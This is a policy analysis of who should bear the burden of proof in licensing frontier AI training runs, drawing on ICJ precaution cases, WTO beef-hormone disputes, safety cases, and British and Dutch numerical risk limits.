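The burden of proof affects what a clean test result means for an application. Suppose reviewers think there is a 20 percent chance that a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and that the available tests catch such a model 70 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If *q* is the initial chance and *d* is the detection rate, the chance that a model with a clean result has the ability is *q*(1 − *d*) / (*q*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *q*), or 0.06 / 0.86, which is about 7 percent. If reviewers must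 show danger, the clean result settles the case in the applicant's favor. If the applicant must show safety, it has to argue that 7 percent is tolerable or run better tests. To bring the figure down to 1 percent, the tests would have to catch about 96 percent of dangerous models.

### Precaution in international law

Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration (1992), states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This lets a government act before it has proof, but it does not settle whether the developer must then prove safety, though governments in the precautionary tradition might expect international law to put that burden on the developer already.

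In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the Hong Kong law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that precaution is a general principle of international law, and that the right to life obliges states to regulate AI against the risk of human extinction. They accept that lawyers still dispute whether the precautionary principle obliges states to act or only excuses those that choose to. They also concede that reversing the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support.

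Advocates of affirmative safety, which requires applicants to show that an activity is safe, can find precedents in international agreements. In the World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, states declared that where people do not fully understand an activity's possible harm, "the activities should not proceed". The charter is not binding, but a 1992 convention on the north-east Atlantic is, and it comes closer to affirmative safety. If France and the United Kingdom wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes at sea, they had to report scientific studies showing that it would not endanger people or marine life. The duty applied only to those two states and that one activity.

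Druzin and colleagues also rely on a dissent by Judge Christopher Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states. When France resumed underground nuclear tests in the Pacific in 1995, New Zealand asked the court to reopen a case from the 1970s. The court refused by 12 votes to 3 because the old case had concerned tests in the atmosphere. In his dissent (International Court of Justice, 1995), Weeramantry pointed out that France held all the direct information, while outside scientists had made only three limited visits to one of the two test atolls and none to the other.

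Weeramantry described how the court could either ask New Zealand for a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to call for an answer, or presume the danger until France proved that its tests were safe. He thought the second approach was well enough established for the court to use, but he relied on the first because New Zealand's evidence satisfied it. Even on his view, France could have ended the case with an environmental assessment that confirmed its claims.

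Fifteen years later, the court ruled directly on who bears the burden of proof. Argentina had sued Uruguay under a 1975 treaty over a pulp mill on the river between them. It argued that the treaty's precautionary approach required Uruguay to prove that the mill would do no significant damage, or at least placed the burden of persuasion equally on both countries. The International Court of Justice (2010) rejected both arguments. It held that precaution could help to interpret the treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof, and that whoever asserts a fact must establish it. The judges added that the other side should still co-operate by providing evidence it holds, which separates the duty to produce evidence from the burden of persuasion.

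Under this rule, Argentina lost its claim about Uruguay's eucalyptus plantations because it had offered no evidence. It lost its pollution claim because the judges found "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had failed to take proper care (judgment quoted in Cariboni, 2010, *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River*). But Uruguay lost on procedure because it had not properly informed and consulted Argentina. In *Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade*, the judge complained that the court had declined to dwell on the precautionary principle "for reasons which escape my comprehension".

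The Pulp Mills judgment is a poor precedent for refusing to place the burden of proof on AI developers. Argentina carried the burden because it accused Uruguay of breaking a treaty over a mill that was already running. The 1975 treaty did not let the court decide whether the mill could go ahead, and once negotiations had failed, Uruguay was free to build at its own risk. An applicant for a licence would be asserting that its training run is safe enough, so the court's maxim that whoever asserts a fact must prove it arguably puts the burden on the applicant. States that want developers to carry the burden should write that into the treaty, since judges will not infer it from a general commitment to precaution. In trade law, a government that challenges another's safety measure must make the initial case against it.

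In July 2025, the International Court of Justice took precaution further in a non-binding advisory opinion on climate change. It treated the precautionary approach as part of the care that states owe one another to prevent environmental harm, and held that the more probable and serious the harm, the more a state must do. Foster, in *Science and the Precautionary Principle*, thinks the judges were also warning states not to act alone with technologies that carry risks of their own. The judges did place the burden on one group. A state that stays outside the climate treaties and does not co-operate in an equivalent way has the "full burden of demonstrating" that it meets its general obligations. An AI treaty could place the same burden on a state that hosts large training runs and refuses to join, although nobody has established that the duty to prevent environmental harm extends to AI.

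### Whether the rule amounts to a ban

The main objection to putting the burden of proof on applicants is that nobody knows how to prove a frontier model safe. The heads of the UK's AI Security Institute admitted this in their November letter to the prime minister. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that research on the internal workings of models had produced nothing that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety, and that formal guarantees for frontier systems were rare. The tools have since improved. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that methods for translating a model's internal activity into text now support monitors the company uses in production, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. If applicants had to prove safety, the agency would refuse every application, and opponents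 say that governments should in that case propose a moratorium openly and defend it.

Defenders reply that no industry literally proves its products safe. Applicants would have to show that the risk is below a limit, and some could. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes an "inability argument", in which the developer uses tests to show that a model could not cause a catastrophe even if someone tried to make it. Such an argument could be enough to license a modest training run well behind the frontier.

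This reply works less well as models improve. Once a model can find thousands of software vulnerabilities without help, as Anthropic's Mythos reportedly could, its developer can no longer argue that the model is incapable of cyberattacks. The developer would have to show that its safeguards hold or that the model won't use its abilities to cause a catastrophe, and Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of such systems reliably. A "safe enough" standard would therefore still mean refusing some frontier runs until the science catches up. Supporters of the rule see that as its purpose. The two camps disagree less about the burden of proof than about whether a pause at the frontier would be harmful or welcome.

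Another objection is that the rule could favour careless developers. A company that lists everything it doesn't understand gives reviewers grounds to refuse, while a careless one files a confident application that omits awkward results. A company could also move its training to a country outside the treaty. Reviewers can discourage omissions by treating them as worse than admitted gaps and by punishing applicants who conceal results, but they can do little to stop companies from moving. If the treaty covers most leading developers, the few outside it face pressure over access to chips and markets. If the United States or China stays out, the rule would mainly slow the companies that obey it.

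Critics of precaution in general add that it can block every option, since inaction has risks too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this argument in *Laws of Fear* (2005), and opponents of AI regulation have relied on it. Druzin and colleagues point out that Sunstein made an exception for potentially catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate, where he favoured a large margin of safety. His exception helps the case for a strict rule on engineered pandemics or loss of control, but not on lesser harms.

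### A shared burden, step by step

A treaty could also split the burden of proof between applicants and reviewers. In the hypothetical case of the twenty experts, for example, the company wants to train a model with ten times the computation of its last one.

The company begins by filing a safety case. In a safety case, as Buhl and colleagues describe it, the developer sets out its reasons and evidence for thinking that the risk is acceptable under stated conditions of use, and reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them. Safety cases spread through industries such as energy and transport after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics complained that fixed design rules did not make companies think about safety as a whole. A safety case has four parts:

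- **Scope** covers the conditions under which the argument holds. Here they are the maximum computation, the security of the data centre, the staff who may use the model during training and the points at which the run will pause.
- **Objectives** are what the company must show, such as a chance of catastrophe below 1 in 1,000.
- **Arguments** connect the evidence to the objectives. The company argues that the new model will not help a novice to make a dangerous virus, and that outsiders could not reach it if it did.
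- **Evidence** includes tests on the last model, forecasts from smaller trial runs and a security audit. The company must also file results that hurt its case.

The agency sends back any incomplete file. Once the file is complete, reviewers have ninety days to name specific flaws in writing. For each flaw, they must identify the claim that fails, explain how the failure could push the risk over the limit, and say what would resolve it. A general remark that AI is unpredictable would not qualify. In this case the reviewers name three flaws. The company's forecast relies on four earlier models, and the most recent of these did better than predicted. The company gave novices two hours with the last model, whereas a real attacker could spend months. The security audit left out a contractor who can log in to the servers.

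The company then has to answer. It removes the contractor's access and repeats the novice study over eight weeks, with the same reassuring result, and the reviewers accept both answers. The company has no better forecast, so it changes the plan to pause the run for tests once the run has used twice the computation of the last model. The forecast then has to hold only up to that point. The agency approves the run up to the first pause, and the company must file an updated safety case to continue.

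If the company had not addressed the flaw in the forecast, the agency would have refused the license. The applicant carries the burden of persuasion throughout, and reviewers only have to be specific about the flaws they find. Argentina's idea of an equal duty to persuade would not work in a licensing agency, because it leaves the agency with no rule for deciding when neither side succeeds.

### Where the shared burden breaks down

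The design depends on what counts as a flaw. Reviewers can name only the flaws they can see, and the most worrying ability may be one that nobody has thought to test. If they must point to a specific error, an applicant with a novel and poorly understood plan could win because the reviewers understand it no better than the applicant does. The treaty could let reviewers object that an argument is missing, for example that the company gives no reason to believe the model will behave the same way outside tests. But they could raise that objection to every frontier application today, so the rule would again become a ban. Negotiators who agree on a "shared burden" may therefore still disagree about what counts as a flaw.

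Answering flaws one at a time can also hide how much doubt remains. Suppose reviewers name ten flaws and are 95 percent confident in each answer. If the answers are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 percent. To be 95 percent confident in the whole case, reviewers would need to be about 99.5 percent confident in each answer. They would therefore have to judge the whole case at the end, and the applicant could lose even after answering every flaw. This removes some of the predictability that made the design attractive.

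Deadlines also cause problems because a developer can assign hundreds of specialists to a safety case, while Buhl and colleagues list the capacity to review such cases as an unsolved problem. If the licence issues automatically when the agency misses its deadline, the burden in effect moves to the reviewers. If the application waits instead, an underfunded agency can block a run without giving a reason. One remedy is to make applicants pay for the review and require reviewers to confirm in writing that they have examined every claim. That would help fund the review but would not fix the shortage of people who can judge the claims and do not work for the developers.

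Even competent reviewers may accept a bad argument because it is long and orderly. Critics have warned for years that safety cases create false assurance. There is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Reviewers should be able to question the people who wrote the case. In the pulp mill dispute, the judges regretted that some experts had appeared on the two countries' legal teams, because the other side and the court could not question them as witnesses.

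Secret evidence could stop the exchange. A government might know from an intelligence source that a foreign service has an agent inside the company, and the company can't respond to a flaw it isn't allowed to see. Anthropic was in a similar position in June 2026, when it said the government had given it only verbal evidence of the weakness in Fable 5. The agency could appoint lawyers and engineers with security clearance to respond on the company's behalf. They could test the claim, but they couldn't ask the company's staff about it without revealing the secret.

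## How trade tribunals judge one state's safety standard against another's

If the members of an AI agency kept their own levels of protection, they would soon accuse one another of refusing training runs without good reason or approving them too easily. Somebody would have to judge those complaints without replacing the state's view of acceptable risk with their own. World Trade Organization (WTO) tribunals have faced this problem in disputes over food since 1995.

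### How the SPS Agreement works

The Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement) governs the rules that states make to protect people, animals and plants from unsafe food, pests and disease. It took effect with the WTO on 1 January 1995. *Introducing the WTO SPS and TBT Agreements*, from the UN's food agency, the FAO, reprints the text. In the agreement's preamble, WTO members reaffirm that a state may protect life and health as long as it doesn't use health rules to discriminate arbitrarily between countries or to disguise a barrier to trade.

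Each state is free to choose its own level of protection. In the WTO's best-known food case, Norway gave the example of one country that tolerates almost no deaths from a substance and another that accepts one death per million people a year. The WTO's rules begin to apply when the state picks a measure to reach its level, such as a ban or a limit on residues. Under Article 5.1, the measure must be based on a risk assessment. Article 5.5 forbids arbitrary differences between the levels a state sets in comparable situations if they lead to discrimination or a disguised barrier to trade. Under Article 5.6, the measure may not restrict trade more than the chosen level requires.

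Article 3 offers a state an easier route if it follows international standards. For food, these come mostly from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, where governments negotiate them. If a state adopts a Codex standard in full, its measure is presumed legal, though a challenger can rebut that presumption. A state that adopts only part of the standard does not get the presumption. A state may set a higher level of protection than the standard provides if a risk assessment, its own or someone else's, supports its measure.

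When the scientific evidence is insufficient for a risk assessment, Article 5.7 lets a state adopt a provisional measure based on the information it has. The state must then look for the missing evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time.

### The ban on hormone-treated beef

American farmers give growth hormones to about two-thirds of their cattle so that the animals gain weight faster on less feed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2017), European consumers turned against hormones after reports in the 1970s of illegal use in French veal and of hormonal irregularities in Italian adolescents. From January 1989 the European Communities, now the EU, banned both domestic and imported meat from cattle given any of six hormones for growth. Many European farmers supported the ban because they feared cheaper imports, and many Americans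 regarded it as protectionism.

The United States and Canada brought the EC-Hormones case to the WTO in 1996. A panel, the WTO's tribunal of first instance, ruled against Europe's ban in August 1997. Europe appealed to the Appellate Body, the WTO's standing court of appeal, and the United States and Canada also appealed on points the panel had left open.

In *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), the WTO Appellate Body reversed the panel's reasoning that a state which departs from an international standard must prove that its measure is lawful. The complaining state must first establish a prima facie case, which the judges defined as one that wins unless the other side effectively refutes it. The defending state has to answer only after that. The judges added that a special burden on states that choose not to follow an international standard would often amount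 to a penalty.

Moving the burden of proof did not save the ban, because the judges did not find the evidence inconclusive. They found from the record that the United States and Canada had made a prima facie case on five of the hormones, even though the panel had not asked the two countries to do so.

The two complainants had studied the sixth hormone, melengestrol acetate (MGA), and approved it at home, but they refused to hand over their studies, which they called proprietary and confidential. The panel therefore received almost no evidence about MGA. Europe objected that the panel had let its opponents withhold the data, but it lost anyway because it had no risk assessment for MGA. A state that refused an AI developer's application could lose in the same way, since the developer holds the test results. An AI treaty would need to spell out the duty to produce evidence and let judges draw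 conclusions against a party that withholds it.

### Why the ban failed

Much of the 1998 ruling favoured Europe. Dr Lucier, a scientist advising the panel, had estimated that of every million women in the United States, Canada and Europe, about 110,000 would get breast cancer, and that one of those cases would come from eating meat containing the hormones. The panel had dismissed a risk of 0 to 1 in a million as not scientifically identified. The Appellate Body held that a state may act on a risk of any size, if it is more than the theoretical doubt that science can never remove. It noted that Lucier's rate would mean up to 371 cancers in an EU of 371 million people.

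The judges also allowed governments to rely on a minority of qualified and respected scientists, especially when lives are at risk. They refused to limit risk assessment to what a laboratory can measure, because what matters is the risk "in the real world where people live and work and die". Europe could therefore consider the risk that farmers would misuse the hormones.

Europe argued that the precautionary principle had become a rule of international law, the United States called it an approach rather than a principle, and Canada thought it might become law one day. The Appellate Body found it "unnecessary, and probably imprudent" to settle the question. It accepted that Article 5.7 and the right to exceed international standards both reflect precaution, and that panels should bear in mind that responsible governments act prudently when a harm is irreversible. But it held that a state could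 not use the principle in place of a risk assessment, and Europe had not relied on Article 5.7.

Europe lost because its evidence did not address the risk its ban was meant to prevent. Several of its reports examined growth hormones in cattle and concluded that the hormones were safe if farmers followed good practice. Other studies found that the hormones could cause cancer but did not examine residues in the meat of treated animals. Lucier's estimate did not come from his own research on those residues. The judges required a rational relationship between the ban and the risk assessment, and found none.

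The AI Security Institute's November letter to the prime minister is serious evidence that AI poses a general danger. But under the 1998 ruling, a government that refused a training run because many experts fear losing control of AI would also need an assessment of that run, or of runs like it. The assessment might compare the planned computation with that of the developer's last model, and explain which ability the government expects to appear and how it would lead to harm. This requirement prevents a government from using a general fear to block a foreign rival. It also favours applicants with novel plans, because nobody will have studied a run like theirs.

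### Reviewing a risk assessment without redoing it

The WTO gave Europe until 13 May 1999 to comply. The day before, Europe told the other members that it could not lift the ban. Arbitrators then capped the European trade that each complainant could penalise at US$116.8 million a year for the United States and C$11.3 million for Canada. The American figure was an estimate of the yearly harm to US exports, according to *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*, a timeline by the Office of the US Trade Representative. In late July the United States imposed 100 percent duties on European goods worth that amount, and Canada followed on 1 August.

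Meanwhile, Europe paid for 17 new studies and had a scientific committee review the results three times. In 2003 it replaced the old ban with a permanent one on oestradiol, the hormone with the strongest evidence against it, and a provisional one on the other five. It then asked the United States and Canada to drop their duties. They refused because they didn't think the new studies amounted to a proper risk assessment, so Europe started a second case.

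The next issue in the dispute was the standard of review, which is how closely a tribunal re-examines another body's decision. A tribunal could decide the matter afresh (de novo review), or it could accept the state's conclusion so long as officials had followed the right procedure. The Appellate Body had rejected both extremes in 1998 and asked panels for an objective assessment of the facts. It did not explain in detail how a panel could make that assessment without redoing the science.

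*United States – Continued Suspension*, a 2008 ruling by the WTO Appellate Body, leaves the risk assessment to the state and limits the panel to reviewing it. The panel first identifies the scientific basis for the state's measure and checks that it comes from a qualified and respected source, whether or not most scientists agree with it. It then asks whether the reasoning is objective and coherent and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Finally, it decides whether the results are strong enough to warrant the measure. The panel may consult experts at each step, but it may not ask them whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

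The panel in the second case had done just that. It questioned six scientists on whether oestradiol damages genes in living animals, often sided with the majority, and said little about the studies Europe had cited. One of them, Dr Cogliano, explained that Europe believed no dose of the hormone was safe, while the North Americans believed small doses were. He said that neither side had proved its view and that each had interpreted the same evidence using a different assumption. The Appellate Body thought the panel should have asked whether Europe's assumption had some support among reputable scientists.

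The ruling also set aside the evidence of two of the experts, finding that their institutional affiliations had compromised the panel's independence and denied Europe a fair hearing. An AI tribunal would often face this problem, because many of the people who understand frontier training work, or used to work, for the companies that apply for licences.

The Appellate Body reversed the ruling against Europe's new ban because of these errors, but it declined to decide whether the ban was legal, since the facts were too contested. Both the ban and the American duties therefore stayed in place, and the Congressional Research Service reports that each government claimed it had been vindicated.

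### When evidence is insufficient

A state that wants to act provisionally under Article 5.7 must show that the evidence is insufficient, and showing that scientists are uncertain isn't enough. In Japan-Apples (2003), a dispute over Japan's restrictions on American apples, the Appellate Body treated evidence as insufficient when it doesn't allow an adequate assessment of the risk. A government can't rely on the article merely because it distrusts a large body of research.

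In the second hormones case, Europe argued that newer research had undermined the international assessments that found the hormones safe. Results from a test about 100 times more sensitive than the old ones suggested that children before puberty produce much less oestradiol than previously thought, so a small dose from meat might matter more. The panel demanded a "critical mass" of new evidence that overturned the fundamentals of existing knowledge. The Appellate Body called this far too strict and ruled that new findings are enough if they cast doubt on whether the existing evidence still allows a sufficiently objective assessment of the risk.

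The Appellate Body also held that the panel had separated the sufficiency of the evidence too rigidly from the level of protection. A state that accepts only a very small risk may need evidence that a more tolerant state does not. Suppose trial runs show that a planned AI model has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 2,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe. A state with a limit of 1 in 1,000 has enough evidence, because the whole range is below its limit. A state with a limit of 1 in 10,000 needs more, because the true risk could be above or below its limit.

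Almost any state could argue today that the evidence about a frontier run is insufficient. If an AI treaty contained an equivalent of Article 5.7, most refusals would therefore probably be provisional, and the treaty would depend mainly on the duty to look for better evidence. A refused run produces no data, so the refusing state would have to name an experiment that could change its decision, such as a smaller run or a run that stops early for tests. The treaty would also need a firm time limit, because the "reasonable period" in Article 5.7 sets no end date. Europe's "provisional" bans of 2003 were still in force in 2017.

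### Levels of protection that no single number captures

A state doesn't have to express its level of protection as a number. Korea-Radionuclides (2019) concerned Korean restrictions on Japanese food over radioactive contamination. Korea had described its level partly as a radiation dose limit and partly in qualitative terms. The WTO's Appellate Body found that the panel had erred by considering only the dose limit, as though any food within it also met Korea's other requirements.

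Governments are likely to set AI standards that combine a numerical limit with other requirements. A state might accept a yearly chance of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 and also require that people can always shut the system down. An applicant with a convincing estimate of 1 in 50,000 but no reliable way to stop the model would meet the numerical limit but not the state's level of protection. A tribunal that considered only the number would be changing the standard it was supposed to apply.

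A government can reinterpret a qualitative standard such as "always able to shut it down" whenever an unwelcome applicant appears. To limit this, negotiators could borrow the consistency rule in Article 5.5 of the WTO's SPS Agreement. If a state refuses a foreign developer for lacking a shutdown mechanism that its own companies also lack, a tribunal can object without deciding how much safety is enough. Such a breach is hard to prove. In 1997 a WTO panel found one in the European ban on hormone-treated beef, but the Appellate Body reversed that finding.

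### What an AI agency could borrow

The 2008 method suits a field in which experts disagree because they start from different assumptions. Judges with no training in machine learning can see whether a government has cited any evidence, whether the evidence concerns the risk in question and whether the conclusion follows from it. The American order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 would have failed at the outset, because officials gave no reasons that a tribunal could examine. But Washington would probably have argued that a tribunal could not judge a matter of national security. Trade law has a separate exception for essential security interests, and the United States has long maintained that each state decides for itself when that exception applies.

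A complaining state needs information before it can make a prima facie case. Under Article 5.8 of the SPS Agreement, an exporting country can ask another government for its reasons when a measure departs from international standards, and that government must answer. The Appellate Body noted in 1998 that such an answer might give the complainant enough to start a case. Dutch ministers had no comparable right when Fable 5 disappeared. A right to reasons is easy to provide, doesn't require members to agree on acceptable risk, and would be useful even if the agency had no tribunal.

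Leaving the level of protection to each state is much harder to copy for AI. Under the SPS Agreement, a country can challenge another's food rules for being too strict but not for being too weak. It has no need to challenge weak rules, because it can stop the food at its own border. Damage from a training run could cross borders, so the most important complaints about AI would be against states that approve too much.

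The 2008 method gives the wrong result in such complaints. In the hypothetical case of the twenty experts, eight put the chance of catastrophe under 1 in 10,000. A state with that limit could license the run by relying on those eight, if they were reputable and argued coherently, even though the other twelve disagreed. A state with the looser limit of 1 in 1,000 could refuse a license by relying on the three experts who did not put the chance below that. Both decisions would survive review. WTO judges let governments rely on a minority of scientists so that they could be cautious, but a lenient government could use the same freedom to take risks that affect everyone else.

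One solution is to treat refusals and approvals differently. A state could refuse a training run on the basis of a credible minority view, but to approve one it would have to show that its assessment also answers the credible scientists who disagree. The tribunal would check whether the approving state had reasoned properly in concluding that the run met the common floor. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated would correctly object that this asymmetry builds precaution into the procedure. Such governments accepted the WTO's even-handed test partly because a bad decision about beef did little harm abroad.

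Reviewing a government's reasoning also does little to catch a well-argued mistake. A government with a large scientific staff can produce a coherent assessment for nearly any policy, while a poorer one may lose a case because it cannot afford studies like the 17 that Europe commissioned. To review its members' decisions fairly, the agency will have to lend experts to those that have none.

### Slow cases and losers who do not comply

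The WTO set up the first hormones panel in May 1996, and the Appellate Body ruled in January 1998. With the time allowed for compliance, Europe could lawfully delay any change until three years after the case began. The second case took three years and eight months from panel to final ruling, which left the main question open. A training run lasts weeks or months. WTO tribunals can't order a government to suspend a measure while a case is pending, so a similar AI tribunal would usually rule on a model that its developer had finished training and perhaps replaced. It would need the power to pause a run briefly and enough staff to reach a decision before the pause ended.

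Europe never lifted its ban on hormone-treated beef or supported it with a risk assessment that the WTO accepted, although the EC-Hormones ruling required one or the other. The dispute ended with a deal on a different product, beef from cattle raised without growth hormones. In May 2009 Europe agreed to let in more of this beef duty-free, and the United States agreed to reduce its retaliatory duties in stages. The quota reached 45,000 tonnes a year. The European Parliament notes that WTO rules obliged Europe to open the quota to other countries' farmers, and American producers complained that Australia, Uruguay and Argentina were filling it.

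In December 2016 the United States took steps to bring the duties back. The two sides settled again in 2019 by reserving part of the quota for American beef. USTR expected annual American shipments under the quota to grow over seven years from around 13,000 tonnes, worth $150 million, to 35,000 tonnes, worth about $420 million. Tom Miles reported for Reuters that Canada had settled in 2017, giving up its right to retaliate after its wider trade agreement with the EU came into force. The EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef under both settlements.

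For trade, this is a tolerable outcome. Europeans kept their standard, their exporters faced duties, and American ranchers eventually sold more beef. A state that cares enough about its level of protection can in effect keep it by accepting duties on its exports. But the arbitrators could set the amount of those duties only because lost beef exports have a market value. If a state went ahead with a training run that a tribunal had found unsafe, its neighbours' expected loss would be the harm multiplied by its probability, and the parties would be in court because they disagreed about the probability. Duties imposed afterwards would not help anyone if the run went wrong. Members would have to agree in advance on a penalty large enough to deter, such as cutting off the supply of chips, and then be willing to use it against a powerful state.

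### An appeal court without judges

The Appellate Body that wrote these rulings no longer functions. WTO members fill its seven seats by consensus, and the United States has blocked every appointment for years. The trade lawyer Robert Howse noted in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that President Biden did not reverse what the first Trump administration had begun. *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, dates the end of guaranteed binding rulings to 11 December 2019.

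WTO panels still hear cases, but the losing side can now appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no judges, and the panel's ruling then has no legal force. The United States did this in February 2026 after losing a case over tax credits (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). At the WTO's meeting on 24 November 2026, Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed that members start filling the seats. This was the 102nd such proposal, and the United States again refused (WTO, 2026, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*). Some members have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, but this binds only the governments that join. Members are also discussing whether to make panel rulings final.

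American officials object that the Appellate Body invented rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and they told the WTO in October that they had counted 56 examples between 2000 and 2019. Whatever the merits of those examples, the complaint matters for the design of an AI tribunal. The SPS Agreement did not specify a standard of review, so the judges had to work one out from a general clause about objective assessment. If negotiators leave the same gap in an AI treaty, judges will choose the standard, and a powerful state that dislikes their choice may stop co-operating. Writing the standard into the treaty would take longer, but states would know what they had accepted.

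The treaty should also prevent one member from closing the tribunal by withholding its consent to new judges. Sitting judges could stay until somebody replaces them, or an outside official could appoint new ones if members miss a deadline. But Washington would have to accept such a clause at the outset, and it has spent seven years defending its power to block appointments.

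## Numerical limits on acceptable risk and why countries set them differently

Regulators of chemical plants, sea dykes and aircraft have set numerical limits on acceptable risk for decades, and these limits are the closest precedent for a risk threshold in an AI treaty. Although the United Kingdom and the Netherlands are neighbours with similar chemical industries, they set limits that differ by a factor of hundreds.

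### Individual risk and societal risk

Individual risk is the yearly chance that a hazard will kill a particular person. Regulators usually calculate it for an imaginary person in a fixed position, because otherwise a company could lower the figure by replacing its workers often so that nobody stayed near the danger for long. Dutch officials imagine someone who stands outdoors and unprotected in the same spot day and night.

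Societal risk is the chance that a single accident will kill many people. A plant with ten neighbours and a plant with ten thousand can expose each neighbour to the same individual risk, but an explosion at the second could kill far more people.

Regulators show societal risk on an FN-curve, which plots the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill at least a given number of people against that number (N). Suppose a plant could have a fire that kills 2 people (a 1 in 1,000 chance each year), an explosion that kills 20 (1 in 10,000) and a toxic leak that kills 200 (1 in a million). For each value of N, an analyst adds up the yearly chances of all accidents that kill at least that many people. The chance of 200 or more deaths is 1 in a million. For 20 or more it is 1 in 10,000 plus 1 in a million, or about 1 in 9,900, and for 2 or more it is about 1 in 900. A regulator can draw a limit as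 a line on the same chart and object if the plant's curve rises above it at any point.

### The British and Dutch figures

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three bands. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. A yearly risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". In between, people may tolerate the risk for its benefits if the operator keeps it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE noted that the upper limits "rarely bite" because most industries do much better. A British construction worker's risk in 1999–2000, for example, was about 1 in 21,000.

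HSE proposed one figure for societal risk, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived beside several industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE described its figures as guidelines to be interpreted with common sense.

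The British guide sets a single point, so extending it to a line requires an assumption about how much rarer deadlier accidents should be. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document on major chemical hazards, assumed that an accident ten times as deadly should be ten times as rare. Under that assumption, the British guide becomes the line F = 0.01/N.

The Dutch limit individual risk to 1 in a million a year for homes, hospitals and similar buildings near a hazardous site. For accidents with ten or more deaths, the Dutch guide is F = 0.001/N², where F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. An accident ten times as deadly should therefore be a hundred times as rare. For 50 deaths, the formula gives 1 in 2.5 million a year, which is 500 times stricter than the British guide of 1 in 5,000.

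| Deaths in one accident | British guide, extended | Dutch guide | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year | 100 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 2.5 million a year | 500 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year | 1,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 1 billion a year | 10,000 |

The gap grows with the size of the accident because the two formulas treat large disasters differently. On the British line, the yearly chance multiplied by the number of deaths is always 0.01, so a thousand deaths at once count the same as a thousand deaths one at a time. The Dutch formula treats a thousand deaths at once as worse. Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Handreiking externe veiligheid* (2024), a guide for officials in the province of South Holland, gives the purpose as preventing disruption of society. Science can't settle this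 disagreement, which matters more for AI than for chemicals because the feared accidents are much larger.

Suppose experts put the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 1 percent of humanity, about 80 million people, at 1 in 10,000. Each person's average risk of dying in it would be 1 in a million per year, which is at the edge of what HSE calls broadly acceptable. But if the British line for societal risk were extended to 80 million deaths, it would allow such an event at most once in 8 billion years, and the catastrophe would be 800,000 times more likely than that. HSE warned that its criterion may not suit even a burst dam, so the extended line is not a sound basis for an AI limit. The calculation still shows that negotiators who borrowed only the individual-risk figures would accept the risk of a disaster on a scale that industrial regulators have not considered.

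### The Dutch change of method in 2024

The Dutch Environment and Planning Act took effect on 1 January 2024, along with the Dutch government's decree on environmental quality, the *Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving* (2024). Lawmakers kept the individual limit of 1 in a million but changed the treatment of societal risk, which the Dutch call group risk. The FN-curve is no longer compulsory, as NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020) explained before the change. Officials now start from "attention areas", the zones around a site where a fire, an explosion or a toxic cloud could kill people indoors. They must still consider the chance that an accident will kill ten or more people.

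The reason for the change was practical. *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), by LPVL, a national platform of safety specialists, reports that an official evaluation found the FN-curve did not match how administrators and citizens think about danger. A map of where people could die is easier to understand and brings safety into the discussion before a developer has finished designing a housing estate. However, it shows little about how likely the accident is.

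The formula is still used as a reference value. In South Holland, planners must calculate group risk if a new development could push it past 0.001/N². If it does, they must examine other locations, lower-risk designs and measures at the source, and describe the risk that remains, but they may still approve the development. The value was never a hard legal limit, even before 2024, so the 500-fold gap is between two guides that officials could exceed with good reasons.

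### Why the numbers differ more than the risks

Ale (2005), in *Tolerable or Acceptable*, compared the two systems and found that identical numbers can mean different things in each. He was surprised that the resulting land use and levels of risk were nevertheless very similar.

Countries set different limits partly for legal reasons. In British law, an operator's duty to reduce risk does not end when it meets a limit. In the key case, Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), the court required the owner to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The owner may stop only if it proves a "gross disproportion" between the two. *Living with Legacy Risk* (Ale, Hartford and Slater, 2021) contrasts this with the Roman-law tradition behind the Dutch system, in which whatever the law does not forbid is allowed. A company that meets the Dutch limit knows it will probably get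 its permit, and its neighbours know what risk they have to accept.

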